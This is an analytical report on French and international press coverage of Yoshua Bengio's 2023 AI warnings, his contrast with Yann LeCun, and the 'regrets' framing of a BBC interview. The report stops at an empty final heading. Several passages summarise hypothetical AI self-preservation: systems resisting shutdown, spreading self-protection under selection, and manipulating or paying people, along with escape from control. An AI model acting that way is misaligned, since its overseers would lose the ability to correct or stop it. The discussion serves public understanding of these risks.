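# How the French national press covered Yoshua Bengio's AI warnings in 2023

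## Bengio, his two public warnings and the French press before 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In deep learning, layered networks of simple computing units learn from large amounts of data. Bengio signed two public warnings about advanced AI, in March and May 2023. French national newspapers interviewed him, profiled him and published his opinion pieces. This report discusses two patterns in that coverage: the portrayal of Bengio as a founder who regrets his life's work, and his pairing with Yann LeCun, a French colleague who dismisses the danger.

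Bengio has close ties to France and was already known to French editors before 2023. His parents, of Moroccan origin, had come to Paris to study; he was born there in 1964 and moved to Quebec at the age of 12, according to ActuIA, a French trade publication on AI. *Main titles and distinctions*, a page on his website, lists a doctorate from McGill University in 1991, a year at MIT, a year at Bell Laboratories in the group of Larry Jackel and Yann LeCun, and a post from 1993 at the Université de Montréal, where he founded the research institute now called Mila. Bengio, LeCun and the British-born researcher Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the press has called them "godfathers of AI" (in French *parrains* or *pères de l'IA*). In March 2022 the French ambassador to Canada presented Bengio with the Legion of Honour. In Mila's *Professor Yoshua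 Bengio appointed Knight of the Legion of Honour by France* (2022), he thanked "the country where I was born and raised". The same year he entered the *Petit Larousse*, the standard French household dictionary, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio in the Larousse dictionary* (2022).

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Both warnings touch on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nobody could repair such a harm afterwards, whereas courts and engineers can repair much of the damage when a hiring program discriminates. A system that plans better than people do, pursues aims its makers never intended and resists being switched off might leave no one able to repair anything. In 2023 the argument concerned systems that did not yet exist, so it was easy to dismiss as speculation and hard to refute.

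The March warning, the pause letter, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write common safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

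They gave several kinds of reasons. Near the top of the letter, they asked four questions: whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two concern existential risk, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary regulation: a dedicated authority, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on generated content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A journalist could truthfully report the letter as a story about jobs and disinformation or about the survival of the species.

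Reporters had a similar choice of which signatories to name. When the letter became news on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories and opened its report with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. But Bengio heads the list in the Future of Life Institute's copy of 5 May, when 27,565 people had signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is second, Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, is third, and Musk is fourth. The count later reached 31,810. French reporters also had signatories closer to home, including Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers, both AI researchers at Sorbonne University, and Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society.

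The extinction statement followed on 30 May, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence of 22 words, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

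Hinton and Bengio lead the list of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents them as the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic alongside them. It also notes that no leader of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. The release quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, which gave reporters a ready comparison between AI researchers and the physicists of the 1940s.

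Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran laboratories the pause letter was meant to stop, and none of them is among the prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute listed in May. They could sign the one-sentence extinction statement because it committed them to nothing specific, with no deadline, technical threshold or addressee. The pause letter has all three, so anyone could check six months later whether the laboratories had complied, and they had not. Bengio, Russell and others signed both texts. For them, the statement put one of the letter's warnings in its starkest form and left out the demand for a pause.

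### What the newspapers had written about AI

*Le Monde* is a centre-left general daily of record with a large, educated readership. Its chief rival, *Le Figaro*, is a conservative centre-right general daily owned by the Dassault industrial group (González-Arias and López-García, 2024, in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*). The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, ranks these two as the main national dailies, with recent totals of over 600,000 digital subscriptions for *Le Monde* and 315,000 for *Le Figaro*. *Libération* is a smaller general daily with a left-wing readership. *Les Echos* is a business daily that favours free markets and is read largely by managers, investors and officials.

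All four newspapers appear in Panos Tsimpoukis's study of AI coverage before ChatGPT, *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2025. Tsimpoukis, a doctoral researcher at the University of Toulouse, searched nine national newspapers for the phrases "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning" and retrieved 13,795 articles from January 2012 to June 2022. *Les Echos* published 4,078 of them, *La Tribune* 2,827, *Le Figaro* 2,405, *Le Monde* 2,113 and *Libération* 647. Half of the articles therefore came from two business papers, *Les Echos* and *La Tribune*, which suggests that, at least by volume, the French press treated AI as a business subject well before it covered the risk to human survival.

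To find out what the articles were about, Tsimpoukis used a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. Software cuts each article into short segments and records which words turn up in the same segment. It divides the segments into two sets whose vocabularies differ as much as possible, then keeps dividing until it has several groups, each with a distinctive vocabulary. Tsimpoukis treats each group as a frame, meaning a way of presenting AI that puts certain aspects first, and checks in which years it appears more often than chance would predict. The method is useful because the researcher does not have to choose the frames beforehand. However, it registers vocabulary and not attitude, so an article that endorses a warning may well land in the same group as one that ridicules it.

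Risk entered the coverage in 2015, when vocabulary about experts' warnings became unusually frequent. Tsimpoukis connects the change with an open letter on autonomous weapons, published by the Future of Life Institute and signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others. When the same institute published the pause letter, again with Musk's signature, this kind of open letter had already made news in France.

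Government action prompted the next rise in coverage. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI, and the number of articles reached its highest level since the current wave of interest began. In the articles from 2016 to 2019, frames about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups make up 22.55% of the material. Another 18% concerns the international economics of AI and the large American and Chinese technology companies.

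Tsimpoukis also mapped which people and organisations the newspapers named together in those years. Four clusters dominate the map:

- technology companies and their owners, such as Google, Apple, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg
- French ministers and European institutions
- carmakers
- defence and aerospace firms

A small fifth cluster contains the Communist Party, the CGT trade union, the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité* and the national ethics committee. AI researchers do not form a cluster of their own. Some of this must reflect the sample, since business papers routinely name companies, but the prominence of ministers and European institutions is harder to explain by the sample.

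Criticism grew from the end of the decade, but it focused on products already in use. A trial of facial recognition at the Nice carnival in 2019 prompted much of it. In 2020–2022 the newspapers' vocabulary split along political lines. *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *La Croix* and *L'Humanité* wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while *Les Echos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy. This split does not show where the newspapers stood on existential risk, since concern about police cameras and concern about extinction do not necessarily go together. The data end in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they do not cover the newspapers' response to Bengio's warnings.

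### Robots, algorithms and the mood in newsrooms

Maxime Crépel, a researcher at the médialab of Sciences Po in Paris, has studied the gap between concerns about cameras and concerns about extinction. *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (Crépel, 2023) draws on 29,342 articles from 47 British and American sources between 2015 and 2019. A language model trained to recognise criticism identified 2,091 of them as critical. Of these, 48% are about robots that dominate, replace or destroy humankind or workers in general, in the distant future or at no definite time. The other 52% are about algorithms that filter, censor, target and discriminate. Their victims are identifiable people, such as black defendants, women or Facebook users, and the harm occurs in the present or the very recent past.

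Crépel's lists put the terms "human extinction", "arms race", "petition" and "Future of Life" on the robot side of the criticism, with killer robots and superintelligence. The extinction statement fits this pattern well. The pause letter fits less well because its question about propaganda belongs with the algorithm stories, so a newspaper could cover the letter from either side. None of these articles is French, so they don't show whether French newspapers divide their criticism in the same way.

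For France, Crépel used software to sort 45,608 articles by tone. They came from 281 French sources, including local and specialist titles, and were published between 2011 and the start of 2021. The software classed 32,447 as neutral, 8,900 as promising and 4,261 as critical, or about two promising articles for every critical one. That ratio is rough, because when the team checked 200 articles by hand, the software was right 79% of the time, but fewer than half of its labels were correct in the rarest category, presumably criticism. Still, the result is consistent with the prominence of companies and ministers that Tsimpoukis found. Both findings indicate that French readers had seen AI presented far more often as an opportunity than as a threat of any kind.

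After ChatGPT arrived, journalists began to wonder about their own jobs. For *Ressenti et questionnements des journalistes français face au phénomène de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), Thierry Watine of Université Laval in Quebec interviewed 30 French media professionals between 17 March and 17 June 2023, a period that includes both of Bengio's warnings. Twenty-five said AI had become an unavoidable subject with the launch of ChatGPT, and many had paid it little attention before. Nine were enthusiastic about the technology, 16 were cautious and five rejected it. Twenty-one thought it was not yet a strategic priority for news organisations, which had to deal with falling sales, competition from social networks and disinformation.

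The interviewees worked mostly for regional newspapers, broadcasters and the news agency AFP, or as freelancers and trainers. None came from *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Libération* or *Les Echos*. Watine had sought out people with some interest or expertise in AI. The interviews were more about journalism than the fate of humanity, but they included a question about the appeal by "1,000 experts" for a six-month pause. More than half of the interviewees were sceptical of such calls. One thought pauses useless because the real issue was who profits from AI. Another did not believe in moratoriums and wanted prohibitions and constraints. A third called the people behind these appeals arsonist firefighters, who spend millions developing something and then warn against taking it too far.

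That complaint applies better to Emad Mostaque, who signed the pause letter while running the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, than to a university professor such as Bengio. All 30 interviewees were concerned about the ethical and legal questions AI raised for the press, and none wanted to leave its developers without limits, so the complaint did not come from indifference to the dangers of AI.

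## The pause letter and the contrast with Yann LeCun

At one minute past midnight on 29 March 2023, Montreal time, Mila (2023) sent the media a press release in French about the pause letter. Mila named Bengio first among the signatories, then listed others, with Musk third after the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell. Journalists could attend an online question session at 12.30 p.m. (6.30 p.m. in Paris), so French newspapers had most of a working day to cover the letter before it began. At the session, Bengio asked for better guardrails and for international talks like those on nuclear weapons. He also conceded that "six months is not going to be enough", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

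Bengio gave his reasons for signing the pause letter in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, an article on his website. A machine passes the Turing test if people talking to it take it for a human. Bengio thought the latest systems could do this, and that people could misuse them to manipulate public opinion. He wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but progress had been faster than he expected. He feared that competition since the release of ChatGPT would push companies to give up the openness of earlier AI research. He also worried that a few companies, individuals or countries would accumulate too much power.

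Extinction plays little part in these reasons. Bengio thought that someone might build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, and that researchers should study this possibility. But he distanced himself from much of the writing on "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future. He argued that risks become more uncertain the further away they are, and that harm to people alive today is "much more tangible". A newspaper that presented him as predicting extinction at this point would have overstated his view.

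### Musk in the headlines

Judging by the surviving traces, French coverage of the letter mostly led with Musk. *Les Echos* printed a French translation, *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*, on 29 March, with a closing note that names Musk, Wozniak and Harari as signatories, but not Bengio. The web address of the paper's news report begins with "Elon Musk and experts" (in French) and mentions major risks for humanity. The Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023) is datelined Paris and has almost the same wording, so both reports may come from one news agency.

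*Courrier international*, a weekly that translates the foreign press, ran a column by the American journalist Peggy Noonan, *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !* (2023), on 6 April. A library summary of the column names only Musk and Wozniak among the people calling for a pause. Three weeks later the weekly published a dossier, *Intelligence artificielle, fini de rire* (2023), whose summary refers to thousands of technology figures without naming any.

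The translation in *Les Echos* also toned down the letter. It replaced both "digital minds" and "nonhuman minds" with "systèmes", so French readers saw a warning about software rather than rival intelligences. Not all of the paper's columnists played down the danger, however. On 31 March the economist Jacques Attali, in *Chat GPT 25* (2023), worried that programs would soon take over even the most creative work, perhaps to the point of endangering humanity.

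In *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments*, the French bioethics association Alliance VITA dismissed the longer-term questions about nonhuman minds as "pure science-fiction". It also doubted that AI would automate jobs quickly enough to justify an urgent moratorium, since large economic changes are usually gradual.

### Koenig's and Innerarity's objections

The philosopher Gaspard Koenig devoted a column to the moratorium, almost certainly in *Les Echos*, since he recalls an earlier piece "in these columns" and his links lead to that paper's site. He names Musk first and Bengio second, and later refers to "Musk and his gang". Koenig thinks the signatories mainly fear that an AI with a form of consciousness would escape its creators and destroy life on earth, which he considers an old science-fiction fantasy. Drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, he argues that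 human beings make decisions with the help of a body that constantly regulates itself to stay alive, and that this gives them something to want. In his view, a superintelligence has no body and therefore no purposes, so it could wish neither good nor evil.

The signatories might object that an AI system can pursue a goal without having feelings, and the letter contains nothing about consciousness.

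A chess program works towards checkmate without feeling anything. Bengio answered the charge of science fiction by saying that researchers had already documented harms such as discrimination and drones that can kill, and that it would be technically wrong to claim GPT-4 will become autonomous. This defends the letter but does not address Koenig's argument about future machines. Bengio came closer to answering it in a later article, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which argues that an AI need not surpass people in everything to be dangerous, provided it can manipulate them or pay them to act for it.

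Koenig is as alarmed as Bengio about present dangers. He argues that nobody can retrace how ChatGPT arrives at a statement, so nobody can properly prove or refute it, and that with 100 million users ChatGPT amounts to a "cognitive nuclear bomb". He cites Laurence Devillers, who had signed the pause letter, in support. Koenig wants governments to intervene quickly but doubts that they can coordinate, and he sees the same impasse in environmental policy. Bengio also compared AI with climate change, but he used the comparison to argue against giving up, since every step in the right direction can reduce future damage.

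In April, the review *Esprit* published a longer critique, *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), by the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity. He asks how the threat can be so serious if six months are enough to neutralise it. This objection does not apply to Bengio, who had said that six months were not enough. Innerarity also fears that a pause would hold back medicine and work on climate change, but the signatories wanted to stop only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Bengio called for public investment in both fields. Still, Innerarity has a point that basic research serves many purposes and is hard to divide into permitted and forbidden parts.

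He is also suspicious of the signatories' motives. A pause could help companies that had fallen behind, or protect those that already had large language models. He names Musk, who he says had dismantled ethics committees in his own companies, but does not mention Bengio. When people complained about his co-signatories, Bengio replied that signing a letter on one subject does not commit him to their other opinions. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't settle who would profit from a pause.

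Innerarity's best objection is that laboratories could continue training in secret, which would make a fairly open field opaque. The signatories asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. Bengio cited the regulation of nuclear weapons as a precedent but did not explain how inspectors would detect a hidden training run. He could fairly respond that competition was already making companies more secretive.

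The two men also draw opposite conclusions from the slowness of politics. Innerarity points to the AI Act, the European Union's planned AI regulation, which had been under discussion for nearly two years and would probably need another two to take effect. He thinks the delay reflects the difficulty of the subject, and that societies must regulate technology as sailors repair a ship at sea, without stopping. Bengio thinks development should slow down because laws take time. They agree more on what the letter could achieve. Innerarity values it as a way to draw attention to an urgent problem, and Bengio, who had little hope that the companies would comply, thought it worth signing to start a public discussion.

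### The double interview in *Le Monde*

*Le Monde* ran a double interview with Bengio and LeCun. *The Question Isn't Asset or Threat; It's Oversight*, an essay in the American magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarises it but gives no date, headline or interviewer. The essay is by Emmanuel Didier, who belonged to a group studying generative AI with France's national academy of medicine. On 28 April 2023, *Le Monde* published an interview with LeCun by Claire Legros, which may be half of the same feature. Its headline appears in *ChatGPT* (2024), a study of the controversy over the chatbot by Antsiforova, Azzam and colleagues, nine engineering students at Mines Paris. In the headline, LeCun, identified as a director at Meta, calls the very idea of slowing AI research a new obscurantism.

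In Didier's account of the double interview, Bengio considers ChatGPT revolutionary and therefore dangerous. He says that nobody can fully understand how such systems work, and that their answers are often wrong but believable, which threatens the news media and democracy. LeCun sees no revolution, because ChatGPT relies on neural networks trained on very large databases, techniques that are several years old. He accepts that it can produce fake news but thinks the real risk is the spread of falsehoods. He considers AI part of the solution, because software could flag machine-made text and reveal manipulated images, much as spam filters catch junk mail.

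Bengio and LeCun may be judging different things. LeCun is right that the technique was not new, but an old technique can have new effects once 100 million people use it. Their disagreement over fake news has clearer practical consequences. If the problem is the spread of falsehoods, the ease of making them matters less as long as social networks filter them, and much of the responsibility falls on the companies that run the networks, including Meta. But Bengio was worried about machines that pass for human, and a filter is less useful against a chatbot that persuades people in private conversation.

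In this summary, both men discuss information and democracy, not extinction, which places them on the algorithm side of Crépel's division between stories about algorithms and stories about robots. Didier compares Bengio's caution with that of the philosopher Hans Jonas, and LeCun's position with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view of law and government. He concludes that both positions lead to oversight of the companies building AI. The comparisons and the conclusion are Didier's own, and they make the two researchers sound closer than they were on the pause.

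### LeCun's case and Bengio's replies

LeCun faced a different opponent, Yuval Noah Harari, in a debate moderated by Guillaume Grallet and Héloïse Pons for the weekly magazine *Le Point* (*Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, 2023). LeCun had no doubt that machines would one day be at least as intelligent as people. He rejected a pause because he thought its supporters assumed that a superintelligent system would take over the moment someone switched it on, which he called ridiculous. He wanted governments to regulate products but leave research free. He also wanted AI models to be open, so that researchers could examine them and large numbers of people could help correct them, as they do with Wikipedia.

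Harari mainly argued that the survivors of Nazism and two world wars could learn from the mistakes of industrial societies, but that a mistake with a more powerful technology might leave no second chance. LeCun replied that the printing press had also brought religious conflict before it brought the Enlightenment. (He was still comparing restrictions on AI with a ban on printing in June 2026, in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*.) He then recalled that Facebook had once asked democratic governments to define acceptable content, and that only the French government had responded. Harari took this as proof that societies need years to understand a new technology. The anecdote seems to support Harari's case for slowing down better than LeCun's case against it.

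On 13 June, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea of a grave threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". As Chloe Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023), he argued that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that nobody would build a system they knew to be unsafe. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

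Nine days later he and Bengio met in Toronto at the Munk Debate, a public debate series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The organisers' *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) paired Bengio with the physicist Max Tegmark in favour, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Rudyard Griffiths interviewed the speakers beforehand, and LeCun gave him the fullest version of his argument:

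- Superintelligence will not simply emerge. Engineers will build it gradually, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which they can test in isolation and switch off.
- Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Evolution gave that desire to chimpanzees and baboons, which live in hierarchies, but not to orangutans.
- Malicious users will have powerful AI, but the people defending against them will be more numerous and better funded.

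LeCun's strongest argument is the one about domination, since it removes the motive that films usually give to rebellious machines. It does not cover a system that resists being switched off because it could not then finish its task. LeCun also told Griffiths that today's chatbots are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if developers could scale them up to human level. He expected the industry to replace them within five years, but nobody had built the safer design he had in mind. His confidence therefore depended on a forecast about what engineers would do. His argument about the off switch is also hard to reconcile with his support for open models, because shutting down one data centre would not stop a system that anyone can download.

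In the same interview, LeCun described Bengio as more concerned with immediate threats than with a machine taking over the world. That description matches Bengio's reasons for signing the pause letter, but it fits less well with the extinction statement he had signed three weeks earlier or with the side he took on the motion.

The tone sharpened in late October, when LeCun took to X to accuse several leading figures in AI of "fear-mongering". He argued that by exaggerating the danger, they could obtain rules that crushed their competitors and left a few companies in control of AI. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open research. Bengio replied in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to dismiss the threat without strong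 evidence.

This is Bengio's best argument, because it does not require him to predict a catastrophe. If the possible loss is large enough, even a small probability deserves attention, and the burden of proof falls on those who claim to be certain. The argument is weaker as a guide to policy, since a government cannot decide from uncertainty alone whether to pause research, license it or fund more of it.

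By then the two men agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Bengio accepted LeCun's estimate that human-level AI could take anywhere from a few years to a few decades. In July he had told a US Senate subcommittee, in his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates. He also ranked concentration of power as the second problem, after existential risk, while LeCun regarded control by a few companies as the real catastrophe. They disagreed about whether strict rules would prevent or cause that concentration.

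### What the pairing leaves out

LeCun had a professional interest in the answer, because Meta was publishing AI models for others to use and rules against open release would have affected it directly. French readers could see that he worked for Meta: *Le Point* named the company in the title of its debate and gave his post in the introduction, and *Le Monde* named it in the headline of the April interview. Meta also came up during the debate, when Harari blamed Facebook's algorithms for spreading hate and LeCun answered that the description was out of date. His employer does not make his arguments wrong, and he was also defending open research as a scientist. But the label "godfather of AI" gave him and Bengio the same standing, although LeCun worked for a company with products to defend and Bengio worked for a non-profit institute.

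The pairing also encourages readers to sort everyone else into two camps. Antsiforova and colleagues explicitly divide the debate into "catastrophists", who want constraints or even a halt, and "accelerationists", who expect rapid development to solve its own problems, and they profile both Bengio and LeCun. They place Sam Altman among the accelerationists even though he signed the extinction statement. The students also apply the division to the AI Act, placing the European Commission with the catastrophists and the French and German governments with the accelerationists. Yet by their own account those governments wanted to give European companies room to catch up, which is a separate issue from whether AI could end humanity.

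The students also report an objection to this scheme. Marie Lechner, a curator who teaches at the art and design school in Orléans, puts both camps on the same side because she thinks both discuss the distant future and distract from copyright, bias and environmental harm. Her criticism is unfair to Bengio in spring 2023, when he gave present harms a prominent place, but it describes his later argument with LeCun fairly well. The students also cite the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid and two co-authors, who distinguish four conceptions of AI: a superintelligence that might escape control, a scientific discipline responsible for making its systems safe and fair, a social system that needs more than voluntary ethics, and a product that companies must certify before selling it. An argument about extinction mainly concerns the first. But economic uses and legal questions featured prominently in the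 1,000 French articles on ChatGPT that the students mapped, so French readers were also meeting the other conceptions.

Researchers' opinions varied more than the contrast between Bengio and LeCun suggests. *Le Point* hinted at this by asking its guests about researchers who saw a great danger to humanity, and by linking to an article on Hinton's fears. The American journalist Garrison Lovely cites a 2023 survey, the largest of machine learning researchers on the question. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and at least a 5% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. Few people would call a 5% risk of that kind ridiculous, and Bengio's argument from uncertainty doesn't depend on a higher figure.

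## The extinction statement and the portrait of a repentant pioneer

On 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement appeared, the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Journalists soon combined the two events into one story about a founder of AI who warns of extinction and regrets what he helped make.

### Executives before scientists

The Center for AI Safety named Hinton and Bengio first in its press release, but several news reports began with the heads of companies. *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (Boyle, 2023), written from Paris for the French news agency AFP, names only Sam Altman in its opening sentences. Le Progrès Égyptien, a French-language newspaper in Egypt, probably used the French version of this dispatch, since its report has a very similar first sentence. That report starts with Altman and Demis Hassabis, then turns to Hinton as one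 of the "pères fondateurs" (founding fathers) of AI. A French editor who printed such a dispatch unchanged would have led with executives warning about their own products, not with Bengio.

The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) follows the same order. It reports more than 350 signatories, lists three chief executives, and then introduces Hinton and Bengio as two of the three "godfathers" of AI. It notes in brackets that LeCun had not signed. His missing signature was newsworthy because the label grouped the three prizewinners together.

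The German broadcaster DW covered Bengio's reasoning in more detail. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports his worry that AI systems could come under a kind of evolutionary pressure to behave selfishly to survive, as animals do. This partly answers LeCun's point that machines have no inborn wish to dominate. If the systems that protect themselves are the ones that last, self-protection could spread without anyone designing it. Bengio wanted more technical and political research on safety and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also wanted to forbid AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals in the real world, which would give them fewer opportunities to act on any interest in survival.

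Bengio's arguments had already made a headline on 18 May, when Fortune published *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens* (Bove, 2023), which reported his fear that commercial competition endangered "the very nature of truth".

### The BBC interview and Bengio's correction

Journalists also had a recent model for a story about remorse. On 1 May, Fortune's *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that Hinton had left the company and regretted his life's work. Two days later, a more measured Associated Press story, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), pointed out that the pioneers raising the alarm disagreed about what the dangers were.

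The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* begins by reporting that Bengio would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. The second sentence says that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and the third connects his comments with the experts' warning about extinction. The article also mentions that Hinton had retired from Google "saying he regretted his work", but it does not use the word "regret" about Bengio.

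Further down, the article quotes Bengio directly as saying it is "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside" the AI sector. He then says "You could say I feel lost", and adds that one has to keep going, discuss the problem and encourage others to think about it.

Editors revised the article 32 minutes after the first version but kept the headline. At first, LeCun's opinion that apocalyptic warnings are overblown came near the end, among other critics. They moved it up to follow the sentence about Hinton, so that the three "godfathers" appeared together, with Hinton and Bengio worried and LeCun not.

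Bengio rejected that headline in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted on his website after his US Senate testimony in July. He calls the headline "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else, and gives what he says were his actual words. They begin exactly as the BBC quoted them, with the emotional challenge for people on the inside. He then says this is especially true for someone who, like him, has built a career and an identity around the idea of doing something useful for society and science.

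The BBC's report and Bengio's own account agree on the first half of the quotation. Both also mention identity, with the BBC reporting that his work had given him direction and a sense of who he was. They differ over "You could say I feel lost", which the BBC quotes directly and Bengio omits without comment.

Both could be telling the truth. In the BBC's quotation, "lost" has no object, and "over life's work" comes from the journalist. Bengio may have said that he felt lost, meaning unsure what to do next, without saying that his past work made him feel that way. The rest of the quotation supports this reading, because it is about carrying on. People also use "you could say" to accept a word that someone else has suggested, although the BBC does not give the question. But anyone who read only Bengio's denial would not expect to find "lost" in quotation marks. Only a recording of the interview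 could settle whether he said the word.

### What Bengio says he meant

In the essay, Bengio explains that he was changing his mind about whether the current direction of his research matched his values. He had been trying to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence, and had come to doubt that success would be good for humanity.

This change took Bengio several years. From the start of his research in 1986, he saw his work as pure science and AI as too far from human abilities to be dangerous. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but did not apply it to his own career. He still felt good about his work while "somehow looking the other way", and he believed human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

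When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he expected, and GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought was missing. He had been working for over two years on a method that might supply it. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an autonomous AI system controllable. He admitted that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research.

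He also uses his experience to explain why leading researchers disagree so strongly. Most people want to believe that their work does good, so they tend to dismiss evidence that it could be destructive, or look for reassuring arguments. He mentions his 20-month-old grandchild and says that on some days he would like to push such thoughts away himself. This bias may well explain some of the resistance to his warnings, but it does not show that the warnings are correct. Bengio allows for this by saying that he may be biased too.

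Bengio bases his case for acting despite the disagreement on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Bengio thinks scientists should follow Fermi when they make claims and Szilard when they make decisions. He followed the same reasoning that autumn when he replied to LeCun that nobody knows.

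### From "lost" to "regrets"

Other publications quickly made the BBC story more dramatic. Before 7 a.m. New York time on 31 May, Fortune published Pringle's (2023) *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*. She repeats the BBC's quotation word for word, including "You could say I feel lost". But the "regrets" in the headline appear in neither the BBC's quotation nor Bengio's own version of it. Pringle also writes that all three "godfathers" had turned to warning the industry, but reports a few paragraphs later that LeCun firmly rejected any delay.

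The headline of *'I feel lost'*, in Ireland's Business Post, drops "You could say" from Bengio's quote and continues with the experts' warning that AI could wipe out humanity. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, introduces him as "another prominent AI pioneer" who, after Hinton, had expressed regret over his life's work.

PaperGeek, a French technology site, picked up the story on 2 June. In the headline of *Intelligence artificielle*, Laurent (2023) announces that one of the creators of AI "exprime ses regrets" (expresses his regrets). He adds that Bengio evidently does not have a clear conscience. Laurent cites the American site Futurism as his source and does not mention the BBC, so his readers could not tell who had interviewed Bengio.

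Landymore's Futurism article, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, appears under the words "Inventor's Remorse" and has a subheading that alludes to the film *The Godfather Part II*. Landymore credits the BBC. He quotes Bengio's worry that soldiers, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic" could easily instruct AI systems to do harm, a passage missing from the BBC's first two versions. He ends with Bengio's remark that it is never too late to improve, as with climate change.

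Laurent translated most of this material, including the quotation about feeling lost, but left out the comparison with climate change, in which Bengio expressed hope that the situation could improve. His article therefore ends with LeCun, a colleague who disagreed with Bengio, had not signed the extinction statement and opposed a moratorium.

| Article | Date in 2023 | Bengio's feeling in the headline | Who has the last word |
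|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 31 May | "lost" | Bengio, on climate change |
| Pringle, Fortune | 31 May | "regrets" | LeCun, on intelligence and dominance |
| Landymore, Futurism | 31 May to 2 June | "wracked with regret" | Bengio, on climate change |
| Laurent, PaperGeek | 2 June | "regrets" | LeCun, against a moratorium |

Laurent keeps more of Bengio's proposals than of his optimism. Bengio had told the BBC that companies building powerful AI should have to register, that governments should audit them as they do makers of aircraft, cars and medicines, and that computer scientists needed ethical training. Of these, Laurent includes government control and ethical training, which he calls a rather radical idea. He does not mention that Bengio was born in Paris, which would obviously interest French readers, but neither had the BBC or Futurism.

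### The test on the national newspapers

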